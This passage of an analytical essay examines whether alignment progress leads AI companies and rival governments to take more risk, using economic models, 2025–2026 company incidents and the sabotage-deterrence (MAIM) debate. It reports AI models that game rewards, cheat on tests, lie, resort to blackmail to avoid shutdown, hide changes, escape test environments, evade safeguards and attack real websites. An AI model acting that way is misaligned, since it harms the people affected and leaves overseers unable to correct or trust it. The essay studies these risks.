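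Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so the dividing line is θ = 1. If developers double both kinds of compute, the odds of avoiding a disaster fall by about 16% when θ is 1.5 and rise by about 19% when θ is 0.5. Nobody knows the value of θ for advanced AI, so the model cannot show whether cheaper compute would make AI safer or more dangerous.

Jensen and colleagues also let developers disagree about A, which measures how much safety a given amount of compute produces. A developer that believes A is high thinks it needs to spend less on safety. Subsidizing the more worried developer does not always help, because its rival may take more risk to keep up. In their calculations, the subsidy typically improves safety if the two disagree a lot, but often reduces it if they disagree only a little.

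### The dangerous valley

In Trammell's model, the developer benefits, by its own values, from taking more risk, but other people may value life without the system much more highly. Suppose the public puts that value, k, at 10 instead of the developer's 1, and agrees with the developer about everything else. When S rises from 2 to 4, the public's expected payoff falls from 6.7 to 6.1. It would have been 10 if nobody had built the system.

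Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, describe a "dangerous valley" between very bad and very good alignment, where releasing a system may be worthwhile for the developer but not for society. If a system is very badly aligned, even a selfish developer will not release it, because the developer too would suffer the resulting catastrophe. If it is very well aligned, releasing it is fairly safe.

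Suppose releasing an AI system would bring the developer $10 billion and everyone else combined $10 billion. A catastrophe would cost the developer $50 billion and everyone else $950 billion.

| Chance of catastrophe | Developer's expected gain from release | Society's expected gain | Does the developer release it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | −$5 billion | −$280 billion | No |
| 10% | $5 billion | −$80 billion | Yes |
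| 1% | $9.5 billion | $10 billion | Yes |

Alignment work that cuts the risk from 30% to 10% leaves society $80 billion worse off on average, because the developer now releases the system. Further work that cuts the risk to 1% makes release worthwhile for everyone. When the risk is between 2% and 20%, the developer releases the system even though society loses on average. This valley exists because the developer bears only a twentieth of the harm but gets half of the benefit.

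The valley disappears if the person deciding counts everyone's losses. Guest and colleagues therefore suggest licences, which would let a regulator block a release in the valley, and an agreement that developers share very large profits. They also recommend limiting how many organisations can build or steal dangerous systems, because a single reckless one could push society into the valley. The same problem arises when a company decides whether to start or continue training a system that could be dangerous even before release.

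A developer may also enter the valley by mistake. A system may look aligned because testers missed a problem, or companies may exaggerate their safety work to protect their reputation. A technique may work on today's systems but not on more capable ones, giving people false confidence about the future. Guest and colleagues suggest it may have been lucky that Microsoft did not use existing training methods to make its Bing chatbot less visibly misaligned, because the chatbot's behaviour made more people aware of the problem without doing much harm. They still expect alignment work to be very beneficial overall if governments and developers take precautions.

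### Racing ahead of safety or waiting for it

Rivals can sometimes restrain each other without a regulator. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can each raise their capability by up to 1 unit per period. A safety threshold, which represents the state of alignment research, rises by g per period, where g is between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms stay at or below the threshold. If either exceeds it, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits.

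Each firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at the smaller rate β with its rival's. The firms may race at full speed forever, or they may pace themselves. A firm that is pacing keeps to the threshold, or waits for the threshold to catch up if it is not too far behind, and lets its rival draw level. In the simplest case, the danger above the threshold is a constant rate λ, called the hazard. The outcome then depends on two comparisons:

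- If λ is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot keep pacing forever. Even racing together pays better than pacing together.
- If λ is above (1 − g)α, permanent racing breaks down. Slowing down pays even if the rival never does.

Between these two values, both firms would rather pace, but each will race if it expects the other to. The table uses α = 2 and β = 1.

| Hazard λ | Speed of safety progress g | What the firms can sustain |
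|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.5 | Pacing |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | Pacing or racing |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | Racing |
| 0.4 | 0.9 | Pacing |

Cutting the hazard from 1.2 to 0.4 makes being above the threshold a third as dangerous. But firms that had stayed at the threshold, where they faced no danger, now race past it and face a 33% chance of disaster in the first period alone. In the last row, alignment research speeds up instead, so the firms give up less by waiting for it and can pace again.

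Both changes could count as progress in alignment, but they push firms in opposite directions. A technique that makes a misaligned system less likely to cause a disaster lowers the hazard and encourages racing. Learning faster how to build more capable systems safely raises g and encourages pacing. However, if capability is already far ahead of safety, the leading firm may race forever, even at a value of g that would have led it to pace if it had started at the threshold.

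Secrecy makes pacing harder. If each firm sees what its rival has built only after a delay, when the rival deploys it, a firm that breaks away can build a lead before the other responds. With the same α and β, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3, pacing can last with a delay of up to about 0.35 periods at a hazard of 0.8, but only about 0.09 periods at a hazard of 0.6. If a period is a year, the longest tolerable delay falls from about four months to about one month. So a safety gain too small to end pacing can still make it much more fragile. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators who follow a company's internal research could shorten the delay.

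*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), an earlier paper by the same two economists, models a different kind of danger. In this model, only developing more advanced technology is dangerous, so a firm that stops can safely keep using what it has. When firms see each other's decisions immediately, they stop when the hazard of going further exceeds the proportional gain in profit.

Suppose each extra unit of technology raises a firm's profits by 10%, while the hazard starts at zero and rises by 1 percentage point per unit. The firms stop at 10 units, with a 39% chance of disaster along the way. If a safety gain halves the hazard at every level, the firms go on to 20 units and the chance of disaster rises to 63%. It would have fallen to 22% if they had still stopped at 10, so the offset is about 2.4. If profits stopped growing after 12 units, the firms would stop there, the chance would be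 30%, and the offset would be about 0.5.

Firms may never stop if they learn of each other's decisions too slowly or think their rival is likely to race whatever happens. Faster detection does not always help, because each firm may then wait for the other to stop first.

### A race for a prize with shared danger

The largest offsets in these models occur where developers can keep going much further. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) finds a smaller offset among companies that are already going fairly fast. In its model, three companies develop AI during a "takeoff period", which starts with systems that can automate the programming of AI and ends with systems that outperform top human experts in every field. Each company chooses how much of its compute to use for making its systems more capable. Arriving early improves its chance of winning a commercial prize,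 but a catastrophe at any company destroys what all of them stand to gain.

Waiting has a benefit because safety knowledge builds up over time. A company will accept another month's delay only if the delay reduces the danger enough, and the required reduction is

N × r + κ × (N − 1) × π

N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is how much arriving early improves the chance of winning, and π is the prize's share of what the companies stand to gain. With Gan's values, a racing company would delay by a month only if that cut total hazard by at least 8.3 percentage points. Under a rule that set the same speed for every company to maximise their joint payoff, the threshold would be only 0.25 points, because no company could get ahead of the others.

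In the baseline, racing companies spend 50% of their compute on capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan then makes safety research more productive in the model.

| Productivity of safety research | Risk if companies kept their old speed | Compute spent on capability research | Risk after they respond | Offset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 50% | 75% | – |
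| 1.25 times | 63% | 61% | 66% | 0.26 |
| 1.5 times | 51% | 78% | 59% | 0.33 |
| 2 times | 32% | 95% | 44% | 0.29 |

The companies' response offsets roughly a quarter to a third of the safety benefit. They have limited room to respond, because raising capability research from 50% of compute to the maximum of 95% shortens the takeoff period only from 18 months to 14.6 months. This again supports the argument that developers who already show little restraint have little left to relax when safety improves.

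Companies may also speed up when safety research becomes less productive. When its productivity falls to three-quarters of the baseline, companies in the model spend 95% of their compute on capability research and the risk rises to 89%, partly because they learn less by waiting. Companies that accelerate therefore do not necessarily feel safer.

Gan's percentages depend on assumed inputs and are not forecasts. The 75% risk and the 18 months come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan chose the strength of the contest so that racing companies would spend exactly half of their compute on capability research. The model also keeps each company's speed and safety effort constant, so companies cannot respond to a rival's lead or to a warning.

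In the baseline, a common speed rule cuts the risk from 75% to 6% by stretching the takeoff period to 69 months. Some compensation remains. When safety research becomes 1.25 times as productive, the best rule for the companies allows more capability research, but the risk still falls from 5.8% to 4.9%.

Companies would slow to the coordinated pace without a rule if each published its capability findings immediately, since none could then get ahead. This condition is demanding, because delayed publication or private research would restore some of the race, and foreign rivals could use the findings too. If only one company slowed to the coordinated pace, its rivals would reduce capability research from 50% to 35% of their compute, and the risk would fall only to 57%.

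Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord calls for safety controls and audits but does not limit speed. If it led every company to raise the share of compute it uses for safety from 5% to 25%, racing companies would put the remaining 75% into capability research. The risk would fall to 54%, compared with 4% if the companies also followed a common speed rule.

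## How AI companies have responded to alignment results

An AI company compensates if believing that its systems are better aligned leads it to build, release or delegate more than it otherwise would. It is hard to check what the company would otherwise have done, because customers pay for more capable systems and rivals keep releasing them, which gives it strong reasons to move ahead whatever the results of its alignment tests. Alignment and capability have also improved together, so almost any release follows some progress in alignment, whether or not that progress influenced the release.

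Companies' own documents show what they knew and what reasons they gave. The documents are less reliable evidence of motives, because a company looks better presenting a release as the result of careful safety work than as a response to a competitor.

### Human feedback and the first chatbots

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind introduced the method in 2017, partly as a way to align future AI systems. OpenAI later applied it to its language model GPT-3. In 2022 it reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. That November it released ChatGPT, which it had trained with a similar method.

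Training with human feedback, an alignment technique, may have made the release possible and so helped to start the commercial race in AI. A chatbot that often insulted people or explained how to commit crimes would have been hard to offer to the public. In the same month, Meta withdrew the public demonstration of Galactica, a science model trained without human feedback, after three days of criticism.

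But the same training also taught models to follow instructions, which is much of what makes a chatbot useful. OpenAI might have released ChatGPT for that reason even if safety had been no concern, in which case the release was not risk compensation. Paul Christiano, one of the method's inventors, argued in 2023 that simpler techniques, such as training on examples of good answers, worked nearly as well. If he is right, chatbots would have arrived at about the same time without the alignment research.

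### Better test results in 2025

Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, argued in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that the problem "increasingly looks solvable". He had been nervous in early 2025 because models trained heavily by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for completing tasks, were cheating on programming tests and lying. Most would also resort to blackmail in staged scenarios to avoid being shut down.

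The results then improved quickly. Anthropic tests its models with an auditing agent, an AI system that tries to provoke bad behaviour, and a second AI system judges what happened. Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, did much better than the models from May, and Opus 4.5, from November, did better still. OpenAI's and Google's models improved at around the same time. Some fairly simple additions to the training data reduced the blackmail and similar behaviour to almost nothing.

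Leike's strategy is to delegate more as alignment improves. In 2023 he co-led an OpenAI team that planned to build a trustworthy AI to do alignment research and have it solve the rest of the problem within four years (AXRP, *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike*, 2023). By early 2026 Claude was writing almost all of the code for Anthropic's alignment research and reading most of the test transcripts. In an informal poll, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25% of their staff rather than lose their AI tools.

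Claude also became a much better programmer in 2025, so the managers might have delegated just as much if its alignment had stayed the same. Delegating safety research adds risk, but it may also produce more safety research. A reader who replied to Leike was less reassured, arguing that human researchers make different mistakes and correct one another, whereas closely related AI models may make the same errors of judgement in every part of the work.

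Leike wrote that researchers are still working on "easy mode", because they can read and understand what today's models do. He reported little progress on tasks with no clear right answer, and called aligning superhuman systems an unsolved problem.

Some people did become more relaxed. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit an AI safety job because he saw "no point" in more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at a British government research agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. Moving to other work is sensible if the problem has become smaller, but if many researchers left because of tests that miss serious faults, safety work would shrink while systems became more capable. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote that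 the risk is "very elastic to how much people try".

### The best-aligned model and the highest risk

In April 2026 Anthropic described Claude Mythos Preview as apparently its best-aligned model so far. Yet Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rated the overall risk from the model's misaligned actions as "very low, but higher than for previous models". Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) had rated the risk from Anthropic's summer 2025 models as "very low, but not fully negligible". Mythos Preview was more capable than its predecessors, and people gave it more autonomy.

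The model's system card, which describes its abilities and safety tests, explains the combination by comparing the model to a seasoned mountaineering guide, who may put clients in more danger than a careless novice would because the seasoned guide leads more dangerous climbs. The Institute for Security and Technology quotes the analogy in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*.

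This resembles risk compensation, but clients hire the guide for harder climbs mainly because of the guide's skill. They would be compensating only if they chose a harder climb because the guide was careful. Anthropic likewise attributed the higher risk to Mythos Preview's greater capabilities. It also gave only a small group of customers access to the model instead of releasing it generally, so its best-aligned model was not its most widely available one.

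Total risk alone is not enough to determine whether a company compensated. Suppose, for example, a new model misbehaves half as often as the old one but can do three times as much harm each time, and the company gives it twice as many tasks.

| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks per day | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Share of tasks with a misaligned action | 1% | 0.5% |
| Harm per misaligned action | 1 | 3 |
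| Total harm per day | 10 | 30 |

If the company would have used the new model just as much without the alignment gain, total harm would have been 60. The gain halved it to 30, so the offset is 0. If the company would otherwise have kept the old model, total harm would have stayed at 10. Better alignment should then have cut it to 5, but it rose to 30, so the offset is 5. An outsider would see the same figures in both cases.

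Anthropic concluded that it had to improve its safeguards faster, because risk would rise with capability if it only maintained them. About a week earlier, Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) had made the same point about the whole field, arguing that models were becoming more aligned, but too slowly for the higher stakes.

In the June system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that the model's behaviour was slightly less aligned than Mythos Preview's, but better than that of other developers' models. Anthropic still gave some partners access to it and released Claude Fable 5, a version with more safeguards, to customers. It went ahead without a measured alignment gain over its previous best model, which suggests that other motives were enough.

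In July, Anthropic published case studies of newer failures, including agents that altered records or hid a change to a program. By then, its models had improved greatly on the original blackmail tests. Developers can train away the faults that a test detects without fixing others, so confidence based on the old test could have grown faster than safety.

### Pauses after bad news

People who take more risk when they feel safer should take less when something alarms them, as Swedish drivers did after the switch to driving on the right. AI companies had many reasons for alarm in 2026. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the company's responses up to August, and OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an earlier pause. The table adds OpenAI's August pause, reported by Fortune (2026); a September delay in model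 training, reported in Lotz's *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (2026); and an October suspension, reported in Newsradio 95 WXTK's *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (2026).

| 2026 | What went wrong | Response |
|---|---|---|
| February | Mythos Preview learned to game its rewards in training | Anthropic discarded three days of training |
| April | Anthropic was creating training tasks faster than it could check them | It froze changes to the tasks for about a month |
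| By July | A long-running OpenAI model failed in ways earlier tests had not covered | OpenAI paused internal access, then restored part of it |
| July–August | Claude models entered real computer systems during security tests | Anthropic paused some tests, and some training for several weeks |
| August | OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models | OpenAI paused some training for two weeks |
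| September | An OpenAI model got around safeguards and reached the internet | OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models |
| October | Claude models targeted real websites, including government ones | Anthropic suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations |

The companies spent staff time and money on these responses. Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy in the spring, and stopped work on most new product features. OpenAI expected its new monitoring to increase the computing needed for parts of its training by about 20%. Experts told Fortune that the computing used to investigate the Hugging Face attack alone had probably cost $4 million to $15 million.

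Anthropic's account also suggests that its earlier risk-taking did not depend on feeling safe. Its security team saw in April that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because employees were using so many autonomous agents. Human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms. During the April freeze, Anthropic found problems in more than 10% of the tasks it was using.

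Anthropic then tested what such flaws can do by deliberately training a model on 80 real tasks that rewarded cheating and putting it through simulated security incidents. The model broke out of its simulated test environment and attacked other simulated systems. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, did not behave nearly as badly. This comparison comes close to estimating an engineering effect, because it isolates what the bad tasks do to a model. It does not measure how Anthropic's managers respond to having cleaner tasks.

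The clearest case of greater use after better alignment comes from OpenAI's July account. OpenAI withdrew its employees' access to the long-running model, then restored limited access after improving the model's alignment, adding monitoring and giving users more control. It would presumably not have restored access without those improvements, so this fits the definition of compensation. But OpenAI had been willing to use the model before it knew of the problems. The restored access was probably safer than that earlier use, and most of the safety gain may have remained.

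After the August pause, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a post quoted by SmarterX, "We expect confidence in safety to increasingly set the pace of AI progress." Bad alignment results have already slowed OpenAI down, and if it follows this principle, good ones will speed it up. In the formal models, developers who are already going as fast as they can compensate little. But companies that hold back for safety, as these two did in 2026, have room to speed up again when they feel reassured.

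The pauses are imperfect evidence that companies adjust to perceived risk in general. Anthropic had to close a specific gap in its test environments, much as an airline grounds planes to replace a faulty part. Bad publicity and the prospect of regulation also gave both companies reasons to act. OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", though it said the attack had made them more urgent.

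The public record is also likely to contain more cases of caution than of relaxation. A company gains goodwill by announcing a pause after a widely reported incident, but it has little reason to announce that it skipped a review because recent models had behaved well. The managers involved may not even think of skipping the review as a decision.

### The calls to slow down

In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower progress in AI capabilities in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He argued that AI was speeding up AI development, and that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had pursued targets unrelated to their task. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a group of agents that was more capable but no worse aligned could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He was applying the April risk report's reasoning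 to future systems, with danger rising because capability grows while alignment stays the same.

On 30 November, Anthropic went further and postponed pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, for its next generation of models from November until at least January. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the company will use the time to improve the models' alignment and protect them from theft, and will wait longer if it is not satisfied. Anthropic also paused general releases of new frontier models until it had better defences against misuse, and was moving more than 100 technical staff from capability work to safety and security.

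Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later models, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). On the same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, in which Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, proposed limits on how far AI should surpass people.

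Amodei said no incident prompted Anthropic's delay, so it is better evidence than the earlier pauses that a company will give up time because it judges the general level of risk too high. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

Commercial motives may have contributed. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, noted in September that Anthropic was winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public, and objected to letting the industry regulate itself. Limiting every company's speed could protect the leader's position. This explains Anthropic's support for common rules better than its decision to delay its own model, which gives rivals time to catch up. The share sale took place on 19 November, eleven days before the announcement, so the timing does not rule out that Anthropic wanted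 to reassure or impress the public.

### Does safety research make AI more dangerous?

Some people think technical safety research could increase the total danger, partly because of the history of chatbots. Methods that make a model do what people want also make it a better product, which attracts money and users. This can happen without risk compensation, since a manager who has never thought about loss of control would still welcome a more obedient model. Risk compensation could add to the effect if perceived alignment gains make managers who do worry about it more willing to proceed.

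Safety research could also help reckless companies take the lead, if only careful companies adopt costly new safeguards and slow down as a result. Rules that apply to every company would prevent this, and so would research that makes safeguards cheap enough for anyone to adopt. Anthropic's example counts against the prediction so far, because the company is known for its safety research and, by Karpf's account, was ahead of its competitors.

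In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) defends what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which a successful company publishes its safety methods and others copy its good practices. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then almost always take more interest in it. He admits that a company in the lead also speeds up the whole field.

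Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic is encouraging others to race towards superintelligence as well as safety, and that even its own standards are far too low. By Amodei's own account, a company can set an example from second place, though with less influence. The disagreement is therefore about whether leading adds enough influence to justify the extra speed it causes, and nobody has measured either. Amodei's recruitment story is weak evidence, since candidates may praise a practice because they think Anthropic wants them to.

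In *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, Rinehart (2026) is more optimistic about competition. He argues that companies need to control how new models behave before they can release them, so they have built better alignment tools, and automated audits now give them a score to improve. He points to the falling misalignment scores of 2025 but acknowledges that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, was an exception. He leaves open whether alignment can keep up with growing capabilities.

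Research on capable models may also be necessary to make later ones safe. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then could not act coherently in the world or deceive people well enough to be worth studying. He compares studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. He argues that, as of 2026, an extra year or two of study could greatly reduce the danger. This is a reason to slow down at the right moment, but little reason to stop alignment research.

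The effect of safety research on companies' caution probably depends on the kind of research. Anthropic discarded three days of training in February because it noticed signs of cheating, and the tests that uncovered later failures led to further pauses. Better ways of finding faults can therefore make companies more cautious. Techniques for fixing faults are more likely to make companies go faster, especially if the tests cannot show whether the fix worked.

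### The missing comparison

The events of 2026 are good evidence that AI companies slow down after some alarming results and resume when they have improved their safeguards. These events cannot be used to estimate the offset, because nobody knows what the companies would have built or released if their alignment results had been worse.

Comparing companies would help only a little. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all reported or showed better alignment during 2025, so none of them can show how a company acts without that improvement. xAI's results were worse, but it also has different leaders, customers and funding. With so few companies, any of these differences could explain why one moved faster than another.

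Comparing a company's plans just before and just after an alignment test would be more informative. Before the test, managers could record when they intended to release the model, how much autonomy they would allow it and which actions a person would have to approve. If they brought the release forward or dropped an approval step after a good result, competition and revenue would be unlikely explanations, because neither would have changed much in a few days. But managers who expected a good result might already have planned for it, so surprising results would be the most useful.

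Outside evaluators may soon be able to collect such records. Amodei has committed Anthropic to giving evaluators from organisations such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, access similar to an employee's. The January decision on pretraining would be an early opportunity, since Anthropic has already said that the starting date depends on its progress in safety and security.

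## How rival governments might respond to a reported alignment breakthrough

A company that waits for better alignment may lose customers, while a government that waits may fear being dominated by a hostile country. The government also has to fear that country's mistakes, because a loss of control anywhere could harm everyone. Some strategists argue that this danger discourages the great powers from racing. If they are right, news of an alignment breakthrough could make a race more likely by making the danger seem smaller.

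### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) apply this argument to superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly every mental task. They think a state might reach superintelligence through an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help. Even if 10,000 such systems sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of development would take a year. They thought that, with the safeguards available in 2025, anyone who started this process at full speed would probably lose control of it.

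Rivals have reason to fear that the first state will lose control of its AI, which would endanger every country, or keep control and perhaps dominate the others. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect rivals to sabotage any such project, first through spying and secret tampering, then through open cyberattacks and, in the worst case, missile strikes on data centres. Because each government expects sabotage, none makes an all-out attempt. They call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

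A government may hold back on AI development because it fears losing control of its own AI, or because it expects a frightened rival to wreck the project. An alignment breakthrough affects these two motives differently.

### A threshold for going ahead

Suppose pushing ahead is worth 1 to a state if it keeps control and costs it 4 if it doesn't, while standing still is worth 0. If p is the chance of losing control, the expected value of pushing ahead is

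(1 − p) × 1 − p × 4 = 1 − 5p

This is positive only when p is below 20%.

The state's leaders at first put p at 30%, so they hold back. Their scientists then report an alignment breakthrough, and the leaders lower their estimate to 10%. Pushing ahead now looks worth 0.5, so they start. But p is actually 25%, which makes the project worth −0.25. Because the project looks worthwhile only when the estimate is below 20%, a report that lowered it from 21% to 19% would also have led them to start, while a larger drop from 30% to 21% would not.

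A rival state that has heard nothing about the breakthrough puts its own chance of losing control, p, at 28%, so it has also been holding back. Once the first state pushes ahead, the rival would lose 0.5 in power by continuing to hold back. It now pushes ahead if 1 − 5p is greater than −0.5, which is true whenever p is below 30%. The rival therefore joins the race at 28%, although its estimate of the risk hasn't changed.

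The first state would now keep racing even if its leaders discovered that the true chance of failure was 25%, because they too would lose 0.5 by standing still while the rival advanced. If each project carries that risk and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one state loses control is 44%.

A failure in the first country would hurt the rival too, but the rival can't prevent it by stopping its own project. If a second failure would add little to the harm of the first, the rival's choice matters only when the first state succeeds, so the rival's threshold stays at 30%. The shared danger gives the rival a reason to sabotage the other project or to negotiate, but no extra reason to slow its own.

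The result depends heavily on how much leaders fear falling behind. If a state loses L by standing still, it pushes ahead whenever its risk estimate p is below (1 + L)/5. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War phrase "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might similarly accept a double-digit risk of losing control. With L at 3, a state would go ahead at any estimate below 80%, so a breakthrough could hardly make it bolder, just as safety gains cannot speed up a company already at its limit.

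The physicist Arthur Compton was at the other extreme. During the Manhattan Project, he set the acceptable risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million. A government that applied Compton's limit to AI would still not proceed if its estimate of the risk fell from 30% to 10%.

### Would a breakthrough prevent sabotage?

A breakthrough makes an accident in the first state less likely but its success more likely. The table shows a rival's expected loss if the first state pushes ahead. The rival loses 4 if the first state loses control.

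| Rival's loss if the first state keeps control | Expected loss when p is 30% | Expected loss when p is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.55 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 3.3 | 3.1 |
| 5 | 4.7 | 4.9 |

A rival that mainly fears an accident, as in the first row, has much less reason to attack after the breakthrough. If sabotage meant a loss of 1 for the rival and reliably stopped the project, the rival would attack at 30% but not at 10%, and the deterrent would disappear. In the last row, the rival considers domination worse than catastrophe, so the breakthrough gives it slightly more reason to attack. Better alignment would therefore weaken MAIM most between states that think they could tolerate each other's success.

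Analysts disagree about whether the threat of sabotage restrains anyone. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats a standoff based on this threat, known as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), as a possible default, but only if sabotage is easy enough. Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND objected in 2025 to the comparison with nuclear deterrence. They argued that nuclear powers threaten to retaliate after an attack, whereas MAIM requires a state to attack first to stop a rival from gaining a capability. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that governments would need a clearer and earlier line for when to act, because a recursion, in which AI develops better AI, might leave too little time to react.

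Hendrycks and colleagues reply in part that spying on AI companies is easy, because a single unknown flaw in iPhones or in the messaging program Slack would be enough to watch most of them. But spies who can see that a project is large and fast may misjudge how safe it is. An alignment technique doesn't change how a data centre looks from a satellite, so a rival might attack a project that had become safer or tolerate one that had not.

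### Secret and shared results

Now suppose the breakthrough is real and cuts the chance of losing control from 28% to 10%, but only for states that use it.

| What happens | Chance that at least one state loses control |
|---|---|
| The discoverer keeps it secret and the rival stands still | 10% |
| The discoverer keeps it secret and the rival races without it | 35% |
| Both states have it and race | 19% |
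| Both states have it and run one joint project | 10% |

Sharing the result nearly halves the danger if the rival would race anyway, but raises it from 10% to 19% if the rival would otherwise have stayed out, because a 10% risk is below the rival's threshold and it now starts its own project. A partial leak could be the worst outcome, because the rival would learn that the other state had found something and was speeding up, but not how to make its own systems safer.

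Sharing also works only if the rival believes the result. Under MAIM, a government has a motive to exaggerate how safe its project is, since rivals may attack a project they consider too dangerous. Rivals know this and should discount its claims. They might also suspect that a published technique contains a deliberate flaw. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that companies could announce hidden backdoors in their models, truthfully or not, to deter thieves.

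Independent checks would help, but some claims are much easier to check than others. Hendrycks and colleagues propose AI inspectors that would examine code inside a data centre and report only whether the project was keeping to agreed limits, without revealing its secrets. Such an inspector might confirm that nobody was building a forbidden model, but it could not easily confirm that a technique would keep a superintelligence under control, because nobody can run the later stages of a recursion repeatedly to test it.

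For the same reason, leaders should be slow to lower their estimates. Hendrycks and colleagues compare controlling a recursion to steering a large institution, which takes constant correction to keep it from drifting from its purpose. In the example, the leaders could go wrong simply by applying a good result about one model to a process in which thousands of AI researchers keep redesigning their successors.

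Finally, the rival has to be able to use the result. A technique may depend on the discoverer's training data or on computing power that the rival lacks. It may also make AI systems more capable, as training with human feedback did, so a government could refuse to share it.

### How a breakthrough could help states agree

A result that both sides have and trust could also make an agreement easier to reach. In the example, a joint project is worth −0.5 when the chance of failure is 30%, so two states have nothing to gain by building superintelligence together. At 10%, it is worth 0.5, which they can divide. Hendrycks and colleagues hope the standoff will end this way, with a slow recursion under international supervision, a low tolerance for risk and negotiated sharing of the benefits.

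A trusted result could also calm a crisis. A government that fears an accident in a rival's data centre has less reason to bomb the centre once its own scientists have tested the safeguards. If the two states also share better tests, they may become more cautious, as AI companies did after some bad results.

However, the breakthrough also makes cheating more attractive, because a state that secretly races ahead of its partners runs less risk of disaster. The states would therefore have to check each other's conduct as well as the technique. Hendrycks and colleagues reject a voluntary moratorium on similar grounds, because each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret.

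Enemies have cooperated on dangerous technology before. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States paid to secure uranium and chemical weapons in Russia through the Nunn–Lugar programme. The precedent is limited because securing them did not help Russia overtake the United States, whereas an alignment technique might help a rival deploy more powerful AI.

### What Washington and Beijing have said and done

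Fear of losing control of AI can restrain a government only if the government feels that fear, and in 2025 the Trump administration talked mostly about the danger of falling behind. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) reports that Trump scrapped his predecessor's AI policies on returning to office and later moved against state AI laws. Vice-President JD Vance told a summit in Paris in February 2025 that "hand-wringing about safety" would not win the AI future. The administration's AI Action Plan, published that July, presents winning the AI race as a national security imperative, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance*.

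The administration became more cautious in 2026. On 2 June Trump signed an order on government review of the most powerful models. PPC Land reports that it allows 30 days for the review, down from 90 in a draft Trump had been due to sign in May, and cites a consultant who said he delayed signing after industry objected. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google welcomed the final order, according to Fortune (2026). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026) summarises a memorandum from the same month on military and intelligence uses of AI, which keeps commanders and agency heads accountable for meeting their legal obligations. This makes clear who is responsible for a failure, but it does not show that those officials could stop a system that had escaped their control.

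Chinese officials have spoken about loss of control more openly. In April 2025 Xi Jinping told the Communist Party's Politburo that AI brings unprecedented risks as well as opportunities and must be safe, reliable and controllable. That September, a Chinese standards body issued a second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which made preventing loss of control one of its principles. Amendments to China's cybersecurity law that took effect in January 2026 call for closer monitoring of AI risks.

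China has also pushed hard for wider use of AI. In August 2025 its cabinet set a target for AI devices and agents to reach more than 70% uptake by 2027. Official warnings are therefore weak evidence that fear is holding China back. They may reflect real concern, a wish to look responsible abroad, or the Party's general interest in controlling technology.

### The White House Accord

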